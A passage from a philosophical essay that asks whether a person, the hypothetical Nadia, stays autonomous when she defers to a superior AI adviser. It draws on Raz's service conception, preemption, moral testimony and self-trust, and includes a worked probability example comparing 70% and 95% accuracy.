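| Babbitt | Not ruled out if it serves her flourishing | Not autonomous |
| Benson's later account | Autonomous if she feels competent and worthy to answer for it | The same, though the aim may be a sign that she doesn't |

Most people would probably worry more about the Nadia who lives to please, and this counts in favor of the accounts that rule out her aim. But someone can think her aim is bad and still think it is her own. Proceduralists can also say that people worry because they doubt she reflected as freely as the story says. People who want only to please have usually not reflected very freely, and Meyers expects women who often use the seven skills she describes to be less likely to submit to oppressive practices. On this view, a servile aim is evidence that something went wrong in how it was formed.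 Friedman goes further and ranks the servile aim lower in itself, which Meyers takes as a sign that Friedman's account is not altogether neutral about values.

The two aims may also be hard to tell apart in practice. If the adviser is pleased when people do worthwhile things, a Nadia who lives to please it might spend her days planting willows by the river, just as she would if she cared about the valley. A strong substantivist therefore has to ask why she is planting them. Meyers considers a version of Stoljar's intuition on which a woman who conforms solely to fit the feminine mould is not autonomous, but one who acts the same way for her own distinctive reasons may be. But if autonomy depends on motives in this way, a list of unacceptable aims settles little, and the substantivist faces Garnett's difficulty of telling which reasons really move a person.

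### Self-rule and right-rule

Many theorists want a theory of autonomy to distinguish self-rule from right-rule. A person has self-rule if she governs her own life, well or badly, and right-rule if she lives by the right standards, whoever is responsible for that. Benson has accused Stoljar of confusing the two. Self-rule without right-rule is a familiar idea. Joseph Raz, whose view Stoljar discusses, holds that someone who picks a bad option when good ones were available has chosen autonomously, though her autonomy had no value on that occasion.

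A superior adviser could bring about right-rule without self-rule on a large scale. It might lead a million people to good aims by finding, for each of them, the good suggestion she is least likely to question. None of them lives servilely or follows an oppressive norm, so a list of forbidden aims would not rule out anything they pursue. Such a list can reveal a bad influence only when the resulting aims are bad, and these are good. A strong substantivist need not conclude that these people are autonomous, because an acceptable aim may be only one condition of autonomy. But she will have to use the other conditions to explain what these people lack.

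Procedural tests at least examine the right thing, which is how the aims were formed, although they might not rule out much either. Friedman excludes reflection that manipulation or deception has impeded, but it isn't obvious that choosing the moment and wording of a sincere, sensible suggestion is manipulation. Christman would ask how each person would feel on learning why the adviser had made that suggestion to her. Some would be appalled, while others would not mind, given how well their lives had gone.

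Susan Wolf holds that autonomy depends on the capacity to track objective moral reasons. Her example is JoJo, whose father, a sadistic tyrant, raised him to share his values. JoJo wholeheartedly endorses his own cruelty. Wolf denies that he is free or responsible, because his upbringing has undermined his ability to tell right from wrong. She does not equate autonomy with having good aims, because people who have the capacity to track moral reasons can still choose badly.

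The capacity to track right reasons should be Nadia's own. She and her adviser together may track them better than any unaided human being, but if following the adviser were enough, the most obedient user of a superior adviser would be the most autonomous, which is hard to believe. If the capacity must be hers, Wolf's view gives us a useful test. Suppose the adviser recommended cheating the neighboring farmers out of their land for the good of the valley. If it has taught Nadia over the years to see what she owes to other people, she will object, and she will owe some of her autonomy to the adviser. If she would go along with it, she is like JoJo. Her adviser has been a better influence than his father, so her aims are good while his are vile, but she could not have told the difference.

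The test assumes that there are objective moral reasons, which many philosophers doubt. Benson's early account avoided this assumption by asking whether a person can apply the standards of the people and institutions around her, but the student can expertly apply the fashion industry's standards and Nadia can apply her adviser's, so both would pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another objection, that Wolf conflates autonomy with moral responsibility. We might decline to blame JoJo because of his childhood and still think that his cruelty is his own.

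Even if Wolf can answer these objections, moral reasons do not settle many choices between aims. They count against cheating the farmers, but they do not decide whether Nadia should restore a valley or teach music. She could be an excellent judge of right and wrong and still have let her adviser choose between two good lives for her.

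## When should a better judge's advice replace one's own reasons?

People regularly let better judges decide for them, and they are often right to. A patient who takes the antibiotic her doctor prescribes, without looking up the trials, follows the doctor's judgment because she has good reason to think it more reliable than her own. This is called warranted deference. She might count the doctor's opinion as one strong reason among others, such as her memory of how she reacted to a similar drug. Or she might let it replace those other reasons, so that her memory no longer affects what she does. Philosophers call this replacement preemption. Joseph Raz made the best-known case for it, mainly with laws and governments in mind.

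### Raz's three theses

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception of authority, is roughly that an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) illustrates this idea with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides and other water toys from the marina.

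According to the dependence thesis, the board should base its rule on reasons that already apply to the members, such as their interest in a safe and well-run marina. The chairman's dislike of children would not be a good reason to ban slides.

According to the normal justification thesis, the normal way to show that the board has authority over a member is to show that she will act better on the reasons that apply to her if she accepts its rules as binding than if she tries to follow those reasons directly. A member who decided for herself which toys were safe on which days would probably make more mistakes than one who followed the rule.

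On the preemption thesis, the rule then replaces the reasons the board was meant to consider. The board has already taken into account that the children would love it and that the water is calm today, so a member may not weigh those reasons again with the board's prohibition added as one more. Raz calls the rule an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. It excludes only reasons within the board's remit, so it gives her no reason to leave a slide on the shore if someone is drowning and the slide is the nearest thing that floats.

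*Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley, 2023) explains that Raz allows a person with an exclusionary reason to think about the excluded reasons as much as she likes, so long as she doesn't act on them. So Nadia could let her adviser's verdicts settle what she does and still understand the case for each well enough to explain it to a friend. Preemption alone would not turn her into the Nadia of variant B, who refers every challenge back to the adviser. But it would remove one motive for thinking the reasons through, since her conclusions could not change what she did.

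Raz denies that following an authority means giving up one's own judgment, because one uses that judgment to recognize the authority, just as one uses it to decide when to rely on a technical device. He also holds that on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, points out that Raz's argument about judgment works only if the person reliably believes that the authority meets the conditions for legitimacy. If Nadia follows her adviser because she enjoys their talks, or because she always has, she is not using her own judgment to recognize its authority, even if the advice is good.

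### Preemption for beliefs

Much of what an adviser provides is information rather than instructions. Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account to cover this, and McMyler (2014) sets out her view in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*. Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces my other relevant reasons rather than adding to them. This is justified by my own conscientious judgment that I am more likely to form a belief that survives my reflection if I adopt the authority's belief than if I work the matter out myself. For example, someone looking for a lecture room might follow a group of people who know the way. Zagzebski thinks the account also covers thermometers and GPS systems, so it should apply to an AI as well.

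Her test is less reassuring for Nadia, whose adviser may have shaped how she reflects.

McMyler has a more technical doubt. A reason for belief bears on whether something is true. A reason to set aside some of one's evidence about the weather bears on how to handle that evidence, not on whether it will rain, so it does not seem to be a reason for belief. This may well be correct, but it does little to undermine preemption as a policy. A person can still decide to follow the better judge on certain questions, and what matters is whether that policy serves her well.

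Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that when a user recognizes an AI as a reliable authority on a subject, its output should replace her own reasons for and against a claim. The main argument for this view is that if the AI reliably does better than she does, she risks becoming less accurate whenever she lets her own view pull her away from its answer. Lange rejects preemptionism in favor of a total evidence view, on which the user combines the AI's output with her own reasons but gives the output a great deal of weight.

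### Nadia at 70%, the adviser at 95%

A simple case shows how much the two policies differ. Suppose Nadia and her adviser answer the same yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given farmer will agree to sell a field. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. Nadia gets 70% of the questions right and the adviser gets 95%. Their errors are independent, so the adviser is no more likely to err on the questions Nadia gets wrong than on the others.

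Nadia and the adviser are both right 66.5% of the time (0.70 × 0.95) and both wrong 1.5% of the time (0.30 × 0.05). The adviser is right and Nadia wrong 28.5% of the time (0.30 × 0.95), and Nadia is right and the adviser wrong 3.5% of the time (0.70 × 0.05).

| | How often it happens | How often the adviser is right |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 68% | 66.5 ÷ 68, or about 98% |
| They disagree | 32% | 28.5 ÷ 32, or about 89% |

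The adviser's answer is the better choice in both rows. Nadia's own view should therefore make her more confident when they agree and less confident when they disagree, but she should still choose the adviser's answer unless she is more reliable on that question. If she instead chose her own answer in a random half of their disagreements to show independence, she would be right 82.5% of the time overall instead of 95%. People may do something like this, as when the South Korean employees followed an AI's pension advice only about halfway.

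So preemptionists are right about which answer to accept, but those who favor weighing are right about how sure to be. The difference in confidence can matter a great deal, as when Nadia has to judge whether permanently removing an old weir will help the salmon. She might go ahead if she were 98% sure, but pay for another survey first if she were 89% sure. If she ignored her own opinion, she would be 95% sure in both cases and would treat them alike.

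Weighing can also change Nadia's answer when she has more to go on than a hunch, whereas a strict preemptionist would have her disregard even strong evidence. An adviser that is right 95% of the time is right 19 times for every time it is wrong, so her evidence has to favor the opposite answer by more than 19 to 1 to overturn its verdict. She might have such evidence if the farmer told her last night that he would never sell. Several weaker sources can also be enough when combined. If Nadia and three friends, each right 70% of the time and thinking independently, all disagreed with the adviser and agreed with one another, they would be right about 61% of the time.

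The assumption of independent errors is generous to Nadia. She has learned much of what she knows from the adviser, so she has probably picked up some of its mistakes. In the extreme case, she makes every mistake the adviser makes and adds others of her own. The adviser is then right whenever they disagree, so her dissent is worthless as a check on it. When they agree, they are right only 93% of the time, slightly less often than the adviser is overall. She may move closer to this extreme the longer she relies on the adviser.

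### Noticing when the adviser goes wrong

In practice, Lange's own rule is close to preemption. The user should withhold or reconsider her deference if the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has a reason that the AI plausibly did not consider. Otherwise she defers. The rule may not let Nadia side with her three friends, since none of them is nearly as reliable as the adviser. And, as Lange suggests, she can usually tell the adviser any reason it missed and ask again. If she tells it about the farmer's remark and it still predicts that he will sell, she can no longer suppose that it overlooked the remark.

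Lange's case is more persuasive about what happens when an AI stops deserving trust. Users may assume it has taken their reasons into account when it has not. Critics of preemption such as Jennifer Lackey worry that it traps people in communities with bad authorities, because they have learned to set aside the reasons they could have used to recognize those authorities as bad. Lange thinks the danger is greater with AI, which lacks the signs of trouble that people look for in human experts, such as hesitation or incoherence. This is less true of a conversational adviser, which can express doubt and explain itself, though expressing doubt helps only if the adviser does so when it is more likely to be wrong.

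A preemptionist can reply that people should defer only to reliable authorities, so anyone who defers to a bad one has misapplied the view. That is fair, but people still need some way to find out that an authority has become a bad one. Suppose the adviser's accuracy fell from 95% to 60%. If Nadia still formed her own opinions and was still right 70% of the time, she would disagree with it on 46% of questions instead of 32%, and she might well notice. If she had stopped forming opinions, she would have nothing to compare its answers with. Forming a view protects her here even if she gives it no weight. Raz's version of preemption permits this, but it takes some discipline to keep forming views for years when doing so hardly ever changes the answer.

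### Can she know that the adviser is reliable?

The calculation assumes that Nadia knows the 95% figure. Raz requires similar knowledge to be available in real life, because he holds that an authority is legitimate only if the people under it can find out, by reasonable inquiry, that it meets the conditions. The more important the matter, the more they should inquire.

Placani doubts that people can always check whether an authority brings them closer to what they have most reason to do. They need some idea of what that is, and people with different values and traditions have different ideas. Nadia can check the adviser's flood forecasts against the gauge on the bridge, but she can't compare her eight years in the valley with eight years of teaching music.

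One reply is that people can often tell whom to trust on questions they couldn't answer themselves. A patient can look up a surgeon's survival rates without knowing any surgery. Nadia could find out how other people fared after taking the adviser's suggestions, including what their friends thought of the result. She could also check its smaller predictions about her, such as that she would be sick of fundraising by June. Such evidence supports some trust in its advice about how to live. But it is weaker than the evidence from the river gauge, and a good record on floods is little evidence of good advice on other subjects. She should therefore defer to the adviser more about floods than about how to live, which fits Raz's view that the extent of authority depends on the person and the subject.

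Even when people can judge an adviser's reliability from its record, they may not base their trust on that record, as the British experiments with AdviceAI suggested.

Placani also argues that meeting Raz's conditions gives people reason to act *as if* an authority were legitimate, but not reason to believe that it is. This objection is a problem for a government that claims a right to obedience, but it matters less for an adviser, because someone taking advice needs only good reason to act on it.

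### Habit instead of exclusion

Quigley accepts that nobody can deliberate about everything, but thinks exclusionary reasons are the wrong remedy. He imagines a government that sensibly restricts travel between districts during a pandemic. A woman's relative, who lives a few streets away but just over the district boundary, falls ill and cannot get proper care. She is not an expert on epidemics, so on Raz's account she seems bound by the rule. But she knows a fact about her own situation that the people who drew the boundary could not have allowed for, and most of us would think she should at least consider crossing it.

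Raz has an answer for errors so clear that a person can recognize them without deliberating. If the adviser told Nadia to cheat the neighboring farmers out of their land, she would not need to deliberate before refusing. Quigley objects that many errors are merely suspicious. The adviser might recommend making a low offer to a farmer who is ill and in a hurry to sell. That could be ordinary bargaining or exploitation, and she can't tell which without thinking about it. But a rule that excludes her own reasons forbids her to act on her conclusion.

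Quigley proposes that people obey good authorities out of habit. A cowboy rides beside the herd and steers it only when something spooks the cattle. Similarly, Nadia would ordinarily take the advice without much thought, but if anything seemed odd she would deliberate, with none of her reasons excluded. To guard against bias, Quigley suggests that a person might go against the authority only if, after deliberating, she is more than, say, 75% sure that it is wrong. This standard is demanding when the adviser is right 95% of the time. Her evidence would have to favor her own answer by 57 to 1, so she would need to be about 98% reliable on that question.

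Raz considered giving an authority's view extra weight instead of letting it exclude other reasons. He rejected the idea because, much as in the calculation above, a person who still disagreed with the authority would be more likely than it to be mistaken. But he assumed that she had no other relevant information. Quigley replies that such information makes some disagreements different from others. Nadia's 70% is an average, so she may have only an even chance of being right on one question and be nearly certain to be right on the next.

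Quigley's argument is stronger against laws than against a personal adviser. Laws have to be crude because everyone must be able to follow them, but an adviser that knows where Nadia's relatives live doesn't need district boundaries. The habit he describes also depends on her being surprised. An adviser that knows her well will seldom surprise her, even when it is wrong, and a habit that nothing interrupts for eight years is hard to distinguish from exclusion. Quigley admits that habits can become too entrenched. His proposal still seems better for Nadia than strict preemption, but mainly if something besides surprise occasionally makes her stop and think.

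### Advice is not command

Nothing so far gives the adviser a right to be obeyed. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, imagines a director who is infallible about morality and always tells people to do what morality requires. People ought to do as the director says, but only because morality already required those actions. Himma also describes Coercia, a country whose officials enact exactly what right reason requires but regard their subjects as an inferior race and never listen to them. The subjects would overthrow the officials if they could. Under the normal justification thesis, the officials seem to be legitimate, a conclusion Himma finds unbelievable.

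Raz can reply that his conditions are not always sufficient and that other moral considerations may count, as they surely do in Coercia. But he would then be conceding that superior judgment alone does not give anyone a right to rule. If Nadia ignores excellent advice about the valley, she may be foolish, but she does not wrong the adviser, and no one would be entitled to make her comply just because the adviser was right.

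Himma also thinks that preemption is usually unnecessary. If a patient can benefit from her doctor's knowledge by giving the doctor's opinion great weight, she has no reason to stop acting on her own assessment too. The calculation supports this, provided that she weighs the two correctly. Himma allows an exception for people so much less competent than the authority that second-guessing it would probably lead them into serious mistakes. Whether Nadia is one of them depends less on how often she is right than on whether she knows which questions she is good at. If she is as sure of her bad hunches as of her good ones, she would do better to follow the adviser without weighing her own view.

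McMyler's comparison with a GPS helps to separate advice from command. A driver who takes the exit the GPS indicates, without checking the map, may be letting it preempt her own sense of direction, but she isn't obeying it or submitting to its will. Unlike a command, which purports to settle what she must do, advice settles this only if she lets it.

Raz's dependence thesis therefore applies to an adviser almost unchanged, as a standard for good advice. The adviser should base what it tells Nadia on reasons that apply to her. In variant C, the company could violate this standard at any time by having the adviser favor projects that suit the company. The normal justification thesis still applies as a test of when to follow advice, but it is no longer tied to any duty to obey. Preemption becomes only a policy that Nadia may adopt on some subjects and drop when she has reason to. Raz went further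 and wrote that anyone who does not let expert advice preempt her own assessment of the evidence does not benefit from it. This is too strong, because a person who weighs the advice well alongside her own assessment gets its full benefit and occasionally catches a mistake.

All of this assumes that Nadia's question has a right answer, as the question of whether the farmer will sell does. If the valley and the music would be equally worthwhile, there is no right answer about which to choose, and the adviser's 95% gives her no reason to defer.

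## Which matters should a person decide for herself?

Even when a question has a right answer and the adviser knows it, Nadia may have reason to answer the question herself. Raz allows for this by adding the independence condition to the normal justification thesis. Under this condition, the adviser has authority over her on a matter only if acting well on the reasons that apply to her is more important there than deciding for herself.

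The independence condition makes little difference with most authorities, because they are reliable about only a few things. A yacht club's board knows about marinas, but people don't consult it about whom to marry. A superior adviser might satisfy the normal justification thesis on almost everything Nadia brings to it, including marriage. The independence condition would then be the main part of Raz's account that left any decisions to her.

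Placani applies the condition to the club's ban on inflatable slides. A member who doesn't care about slides loses nothing by letting the board decide. If deciding about slides were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might lack authority over her on that matter, however good its judgment.

Raz gives no list of matters that people should decide for themselves, and he probably couldn't, because, as Kirby explains, he treats autonomy as one part of a good life, which other reasons can outweigh. Whether a person should decide for herself therefore depends on how much is at stake in each case. Nadia might accept a somewhat duller job in order to choose it herself, but not ten years of misery. Placani adds that people may be unable to compare the value of choosing for themselves with the value of a better outcome at all. Nobody can say, for example, how much happier a marriage would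 have to be to justify letting someone else choose the husband.

A person who listens to advice and then makes up her own mind still decides for herself. It is less clear that Nadia does so if she lets the advice settle the matter. She might get a worse outcome, or she might not understand why the choice was right, though a good explanation could fix the second problem. If the outcome is excellent and she understands the choice perfectly, but something still seems to be missing, the loss must be that the choice was not hers.

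### A partner and a vocation

Suppose the adviser can predict better than Nadia which of two men she would be happy with. If only her happiness mattered, she should follow its advice. But the man she marries presumably wants her to have chosen him. If he learned that she had married him because the adviser ranked him first, he could reasonably be hurt, and explaining the ranking would not help much, because he minds that the choice was not hers. It can become hers later, though, as people in arranged marriages can come to love each other. And an adviser that only introduced the couple would have done no more than friends often do.

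With a vocation, more of the loss is likely to be in understanding. Restoring a valley takes thousands of small decisions, such as whether to let a particular field flood, and if Nadia doesn't grasp what is good about the project, she will have to ask about each one. Explanation and practice can give her this understanding. But Raz describes autonomous people as "part creators of their own moral world", which Kirby takes to mean that they partly define what is valuable for them through their projects, commitments and relationships. On Raz's view, someone who merely carries out a vocation that another has assigned her misses this, even if she has learned to do it well and knows why it matters.

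### Moral convictions

Philosophers have argued most about deference on moral questions. Alison Hills surveys this debate in *Moral Testimony* (2013). In her best-known example, Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but realizes that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Few people would object if Eleanor trusted her friend about whether animals can suffer, but many feel that she should make up her own mind about whether eating them is wrong.

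Hills thinks Eleanor lacks moral understanding. To understand why eating meat is wrong, Eleanor would have to be able to follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She would also have to be able to draw the conclusion from the explanation, supply the explanation when given the conclusion, and do both in similar cases. Like swimming, these abilities take practice, and a friend cannot simply pass them on.

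They matter partly because they help people judge new cases. They also matter because, for Hills, an action has moral worth only if a person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth. Julia Markovits disagrees. She thinks acting on moral testimony can be like taking a medicine because a doctor recommends it, which seems to be acting for a good reason. Hills replies that the patient still lacks the doctor's expertise, and that a person who defers to a moral expert likewise lacks something the expert has.

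Hills doesn't think everyone should always judge for themselves. A temperate person can have one glass of wine and stop, but someone who can't stop at one should not try to imitate him. Karen Jones's example is Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognizing it. He should believe the women who tell him that a man is sexist, even when he can't see why.

Hills's objection applies mainly to verdicts given without reasons. Hills does not object to advice that a person critically assesses, and Nadia's adviser can give reasons, discuss them, and make up similar cases for her to practise on. If Nadia has the abilities Hills describes, it hardly matters that she acquired them in conversation with an AI.

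McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, treats the oddity of moral deference as a problem for moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts. If there are such facts, it is puzzling that learning them from someone who knows seems odd, when learning about the weather that way does not. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a simple explanation. Other people are usually no better than we are at moral judgment, and it is odd to defer to an equal on any subject. If this is the whole explanation, deferring to an adviser with better moral judgment should not seem odd.

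But many people do find moral deference odd. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as readily as a map app gives directions. He thinks something would be wrong with using it, and his explanation concerns character. A user might know that she ought to give to the needy but feel no urge to do so, and her belief might be unconnected to anything else she thinks. Hills answers that the feelings and connections can come later, so trusting a reliable source might be a first step towards virtue. Deferring could also be right even if it is second best. Howell himself allows that people should perhaps almost always defer when learning a moral fact any other way would be very burdensome, because otherwise they risk acting wrongly.

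In *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, Brick (2024) tested another explanation, proposed by Andreas Mogensen, that people who defer on moral questions seem untrue to themselves. Brick recruited 451 people for a first experiment and 901 for a second. In the first, people rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that Eleanor was being true to herself. The average was 2.5 when she took her friend's word and 3.8 when she thought the matter through and reached the same conclusion. The second experiment used a seven-point scale and added a version in which Eleanor asks how to cook meat. Taking her friend's word lowered the average rating from 5.1 to 3.6 on the moral question, but only from 5.6 to 4.9 on cooking. It also made people like her less on the moral question, but did not affect how they felt about her on cooking.

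The comparison with cooking is not quite fair, because only the moral story mentioned that Eleanor asked her friend "rather than thinking further". People may partly have been judging her for not bothering to think. The results also show only what people feel. Mogensen believes that the ideal of being true to oneself does not survive scrutiny, and that the unease is therefore a poor reason not to defer.

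### Deferring to avoid doing wrong

David Enoch, in *Moral Deference* (2014), argues that deferring to a moral expert can be admirable and even obligatory, because people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimize their risk of doing wrong. Suppose that removing the old weir might flood a family's garden, and Nadia must judge whether she may go ahead without their consent. If her adviser is better at such questions, relying on her own judgment makes her more likely to wrong the family. They could fairly complain that she had put their interests at greater risk so that her convictions would be her own.

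Enoch still finds moral deference fishy, and he traces this to emotion. People who judge well usually care about the particular thing that is good or bad, such as an animal's pain, and not only about doing what is right. After hearing her friend's verdict, Eleanor might avoid meat because eating it is wrong, without feeling anything for the animals. This seems a real loss, but a small one compared with wronging someone.

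Enoch's argument is much weaker when Nadia is choosing an aim for her own life. If she restores the valley when teaching music would have been better for her, she has wronged nobody, so a duty to avoid wrongdoing gives her no reason to defer to the adviser. Hills's point about moral worth doesn't apply either, since neither choice is morally required. Any objection to letting the adviser choose must therefore have another basis.

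A person doesn't have to decide a matter for herself just because it concerns what she ought to do. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* points out that deference seems perfectly appropriate in etiquette and logic. But Enoch observes that people are also uneasy about deference on some subjects besides morality. A defendant's dealings with her lawyer suggest where the line might fall. She can let the lawyer choose the defense most likely to succeed. If the lawyer also decided whether she should confess for the sake of her conscience, most people would feel that he had taken over a decision that was hers.

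### Are aims discovered or settled?

Ranking her own values is, like the confession, something Nadia has to do herself. Suppose the adviser tells her that, judging by eight years of conversation, she cares more about friendship than achievement. This may well describe her past choices more accurately than she could. But if she is then offered a post abroad, far from her friends, she has to decide which will matter more to her from now on, and her past choices don't oblige her to stay the same. If the adviser decided this for her, it would be setting the standard by which she judges its other advice, and the ranking would not be her own even if the adviser fully explained it.

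A similar point may apply to aims. Raz is a realist about reasons, so he thinks whether Nadia has a reason to do something doesn't depend on what she believes. He also thinks people help create what is valuable for them. These views are compatible if commitments give people new reasons. Before Nadia chose, working in the valley and teaching music were both worthwhile. Now that she has given years to the valley, she has reasons to see the willows established and not to let the volunteers down. She has no such reasons to teach music, but she would if she had chosen it. When she first asked which of the two should be her life's work, there may have been no fact for the adviser to know, because only her commitment could settle the question.

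The adviser might still have predicted that she would choose the valley. But a prediction that she will do something is not a reason to do it. If she chose the valley because of the prediction, the prediction would have helped make itself true.

The obvious reply is that there are many facts about which aim will suit her. The adviser might know that she is happiest outdoors, or that people like her usually give up teaching within two years. The Cosmos Institute opposes handing such choices to AI, but its *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* sets out the case for doing so. On this view, people are bad at satisfying their own preferences: they eat and drink too much, and fall in and out of love. If an AI can predict what will sustain them, it seems perverse to prefer their own guesses.

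The reply is right about the facts, and Nadia would be foolish to ignore them. They might rule out music altogether, but often they will leave several aims that would each sustain her in a different way. One might bring more contentment and another more pride, and then she has to decide which she cares about more. The adviser may also influence what sustains her. If it spends eight years encouraging her work in the valley, it will have caused part of her satisfaction. The Cosmos Institute raises the same problem when it asks how anyone could tell genuine well-being from desires that a system had produced.

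Aims seem to be partly discovered and partly decided, in proportions that differ from person to person. A woman with one great talent and no other interests may have little left to decide. Where several good aims remain, Nadia could reasonably toss a coin, provided that she then committed herself to the result. For a single choice, she could perhaps let the adviser pick instead. But if it broke every tie for many years, it might give her life a consistent direction that she had never chosen, which random coin tosses would not do. This could happen even if the adviser never recommended anything worse than the alternative.

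### Decisions that someone has to own

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that AI should not make certain decisions even if it makes them correctly. When a judge sentences a defendant to life in prison, or someone refuses to pay for a patient's life-saving treatment, the person affected is entitled to a decision by a moral agent who appreciates what it will mean for their life. The agent must endorse the decision and take responsibility for it. Reporting an AI's conclusion is not enough, even if every human expert agrees with it.

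Susienka's first main reason is that defendants and patients deserve what Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect owed to every person simply as a person. She thinks an AI cannot give it, because it lacks self-consciousness and shares none of our vulnerability. Her second is that an AI judges people by statistics about others who resemble them. This objection is fair against software that scores defendants by their likelihood of reoffending, but less fair against an adviser that has talked with one woman every day for eight years.

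This first argument concerns what people owe to those whose fate they decide, so it doesn't directly cover Nadia's choice of an aim for herself. One could extend it by holding, as Thomas Hill does, that people have duties to themselves, but Susienka's examples rest on special relationships such as those between doctors and patients. Susienka's argument extends more naturally to Nadia's husband. If Nadia left him because the adviser recommended it, and told him so, he could object that she owed him a decision of her own and had instead passed on the adviser's verdict. His objection would stand even if the marriage was beyond saving.

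Susienka's other worry is that people who hand decisions over to AI will stop feeling responsible for themselves and their societies, and that the capacities they need to take responsibility will decline. She takes the idea from John Dewey, who thought that democracies break down when people no longer feel that their contributions matter. The argument applies to decisions about one's own life as well, because Susienka holds that only moral agents can take responsibility for the values they live by. It is partly a prediction about how people will change, and she supports it with an analogy to political exclusion rather than a study of people who rely on AI.

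Even if Susienka is right, a person can own a decision she did not originate. A doctor can accept an AI's recommendation, endorse it for this patient, and answer for the result. By the same standard, Nadia can take the idea of the valley from her adviser and make it her own. Susienka's argument therefore supports making a suggestion one's own more than it supports refusing one. But she warns that people assigned to check an AI's decisions seldom overrule it, because of psychological and institutional pressure. Nadia has no employer pressing her to agree, but eight years of good advice might make her almost as reluctant to overrule her adviser.

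### Deciding to follow the adviser

Nadia might also think the matter over and decide for herself to follow the adviser's choice of aim. Gur (2024) argues in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* that this doesn't remove the conflict between authority and autonomy. Even if Raz's account succeeds, one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another.

Kirby separates two things that Raz calls autonomy. One is acting on one's own judgment, all things considered. Raz thinks reason never justifies giving this up, and Nadia still does it if she judges that she should follow the adviser. The other is the value of partly creating one's own life, which can be outweighed. She may still lose this value by following the adviser, since the adviser might then do most of the creating.

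A woman who enters a convent and vows obedience lets others direct her days, but obedience is part of the life she has committed herself to. Nadia doesn't value following her adviser for its own sake, so how much she decides for herself depends on which questions she leaves to it. If all she can say about her purpose is that she wants to do whatever would be best, she has left nearly everything to the adviser. If she has decided to spend her life caring for living things and asks where she could do the most good, she has settled much more herself.

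She could also follow the AI's suggestion for a year and then decide whether to commit herself. By doing the work, she would learn what it is like more fully than she could from a prediction. She would be responsible for both decisions, but she would make the second with some experience of that life.

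## Can a person keep trust in her own judgment beside a better judge?

If Nadia spends a year in the valley before deciding whether to commit herself, she will have to judge how the year went. Her adviser may be better placed to judge, because it heard about every day, including a miserable fortnight in March that she has forgotten. She could sensibly ask it about March. But if she asked it whether she had been happy, because she no longer believed she could tell, she would have too little self-trust, which is reliance on one's own competence to judge and to act on that judgment. Some philosophers hold that nobody can be autonomous without self-trust.

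### Two accounts of self-trust

In *Self-Trust, Autonomy, and Self-Esteem*, Trudy Govier (1993) describes self-trust in the same terms as trust in other people. Someone who trusts a friend thinks well of his motives and competence, and is willing to depend on him even though he may let her down. A person can take the same attitude toward herself.

Govier makes this attitude a condition of autonomy because reflection does little for a person who won't rely on it. If a woman thinks hard about whether to leave her job and concludes that she should, but then dismisses the conclusion because it is only hers, she is no more in charge of her life than before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Govier thinks such reliance requires a sense of one's own basic competence and worth that can survive criticism. She looks at survivors of rape and incest, who tended to blame themselves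 afterwards and to think less of their own competence and judgment. Govier requires only a core of self-trust for autonomy, which leaves room for trusting others, and she accepts that a person can trust herself too much.

McLeod (1999) also starts from trust between people, and she developed her account from women's experiences in reproductive medicine. One of her cases is Anna, who miscarried at six weeks and was in turmoil afterwards. People tend not to see such an early loss as something to grieve, and tell women it was a blessing in disguise. Anna came to feel incompetent even to say what she felt, which McLeod attributes partly to other people's failure to take her grief seriously.

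For McLeod, self-trust is a moral attitude of optimism about one's own competence and integrity, and having it is part of treating oneself as one should. It must also be justified, so a person who overestimates her competence lacks the self-trust that autonomy requires, and a person who underestimates it is wrong to distrust herself. McLeod's condition for autonomy therefore depends partly on how competent the person really is, whereas on Govier's account other people affect autonomy by strengthening or damaging an attitude.

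This second requirement causes trouble for Nadia. The people around Anna were wrong to make her doubt her feelings, but Nadia's adviser is the better judge, even of what she will find worthwhile. If self-trust has to be justified, she may seem to have as much reason to distrust herself as to distrust a watch she knows runs slow.

### Good enough or best available

That conclusion follows only if justified self-trust requires that nobody better be available. More plausibly, a person may trust her own judgment once she is competent enough for the decision in front of her. If self-trust depended on ranking instead, anyone with a wiser friend would already have trouble justifying it, and a woman could lose her autonomy when a better adviser went on sale, although nothing about her had changed. McLeod's talk of overestimating and underestimating also fits a threshold better than a ranking, because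 a person can estimate her competence correctly and still know someone who has more of it.

Medicine already treats patients this way. *Autonomía relacional, autoridad normativa y perfeccionismo* (Mackenzie, 2019; a Spanish translation of her 2008 paper) discusses Ms B, a 43-year-old Englishwoman paralysed from the neck down by a malformation of blood vessels in her spinal cord. She asked her hospital to switch off her ventilator. Psychiatrists found her competent to make the request, but two of them changed their minds, and the ventilator stayed on. The hospital wanted her to try a programme that would gradually wean her off it. When she took the hospital to court in 2002, spinal specialists argued that she could not be well enough informed to refuse the programme because she had never experienced it.

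The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, rejected that argument and ruled for Ms B. The specialists surely knew far more than Ms B about spinal injuries, and they may even have been better at predicting how she would feel in a year. But the court did not require her to be a better judge than her doctors. She was competent because she understood her condition and the options, and had reasons for her choice.

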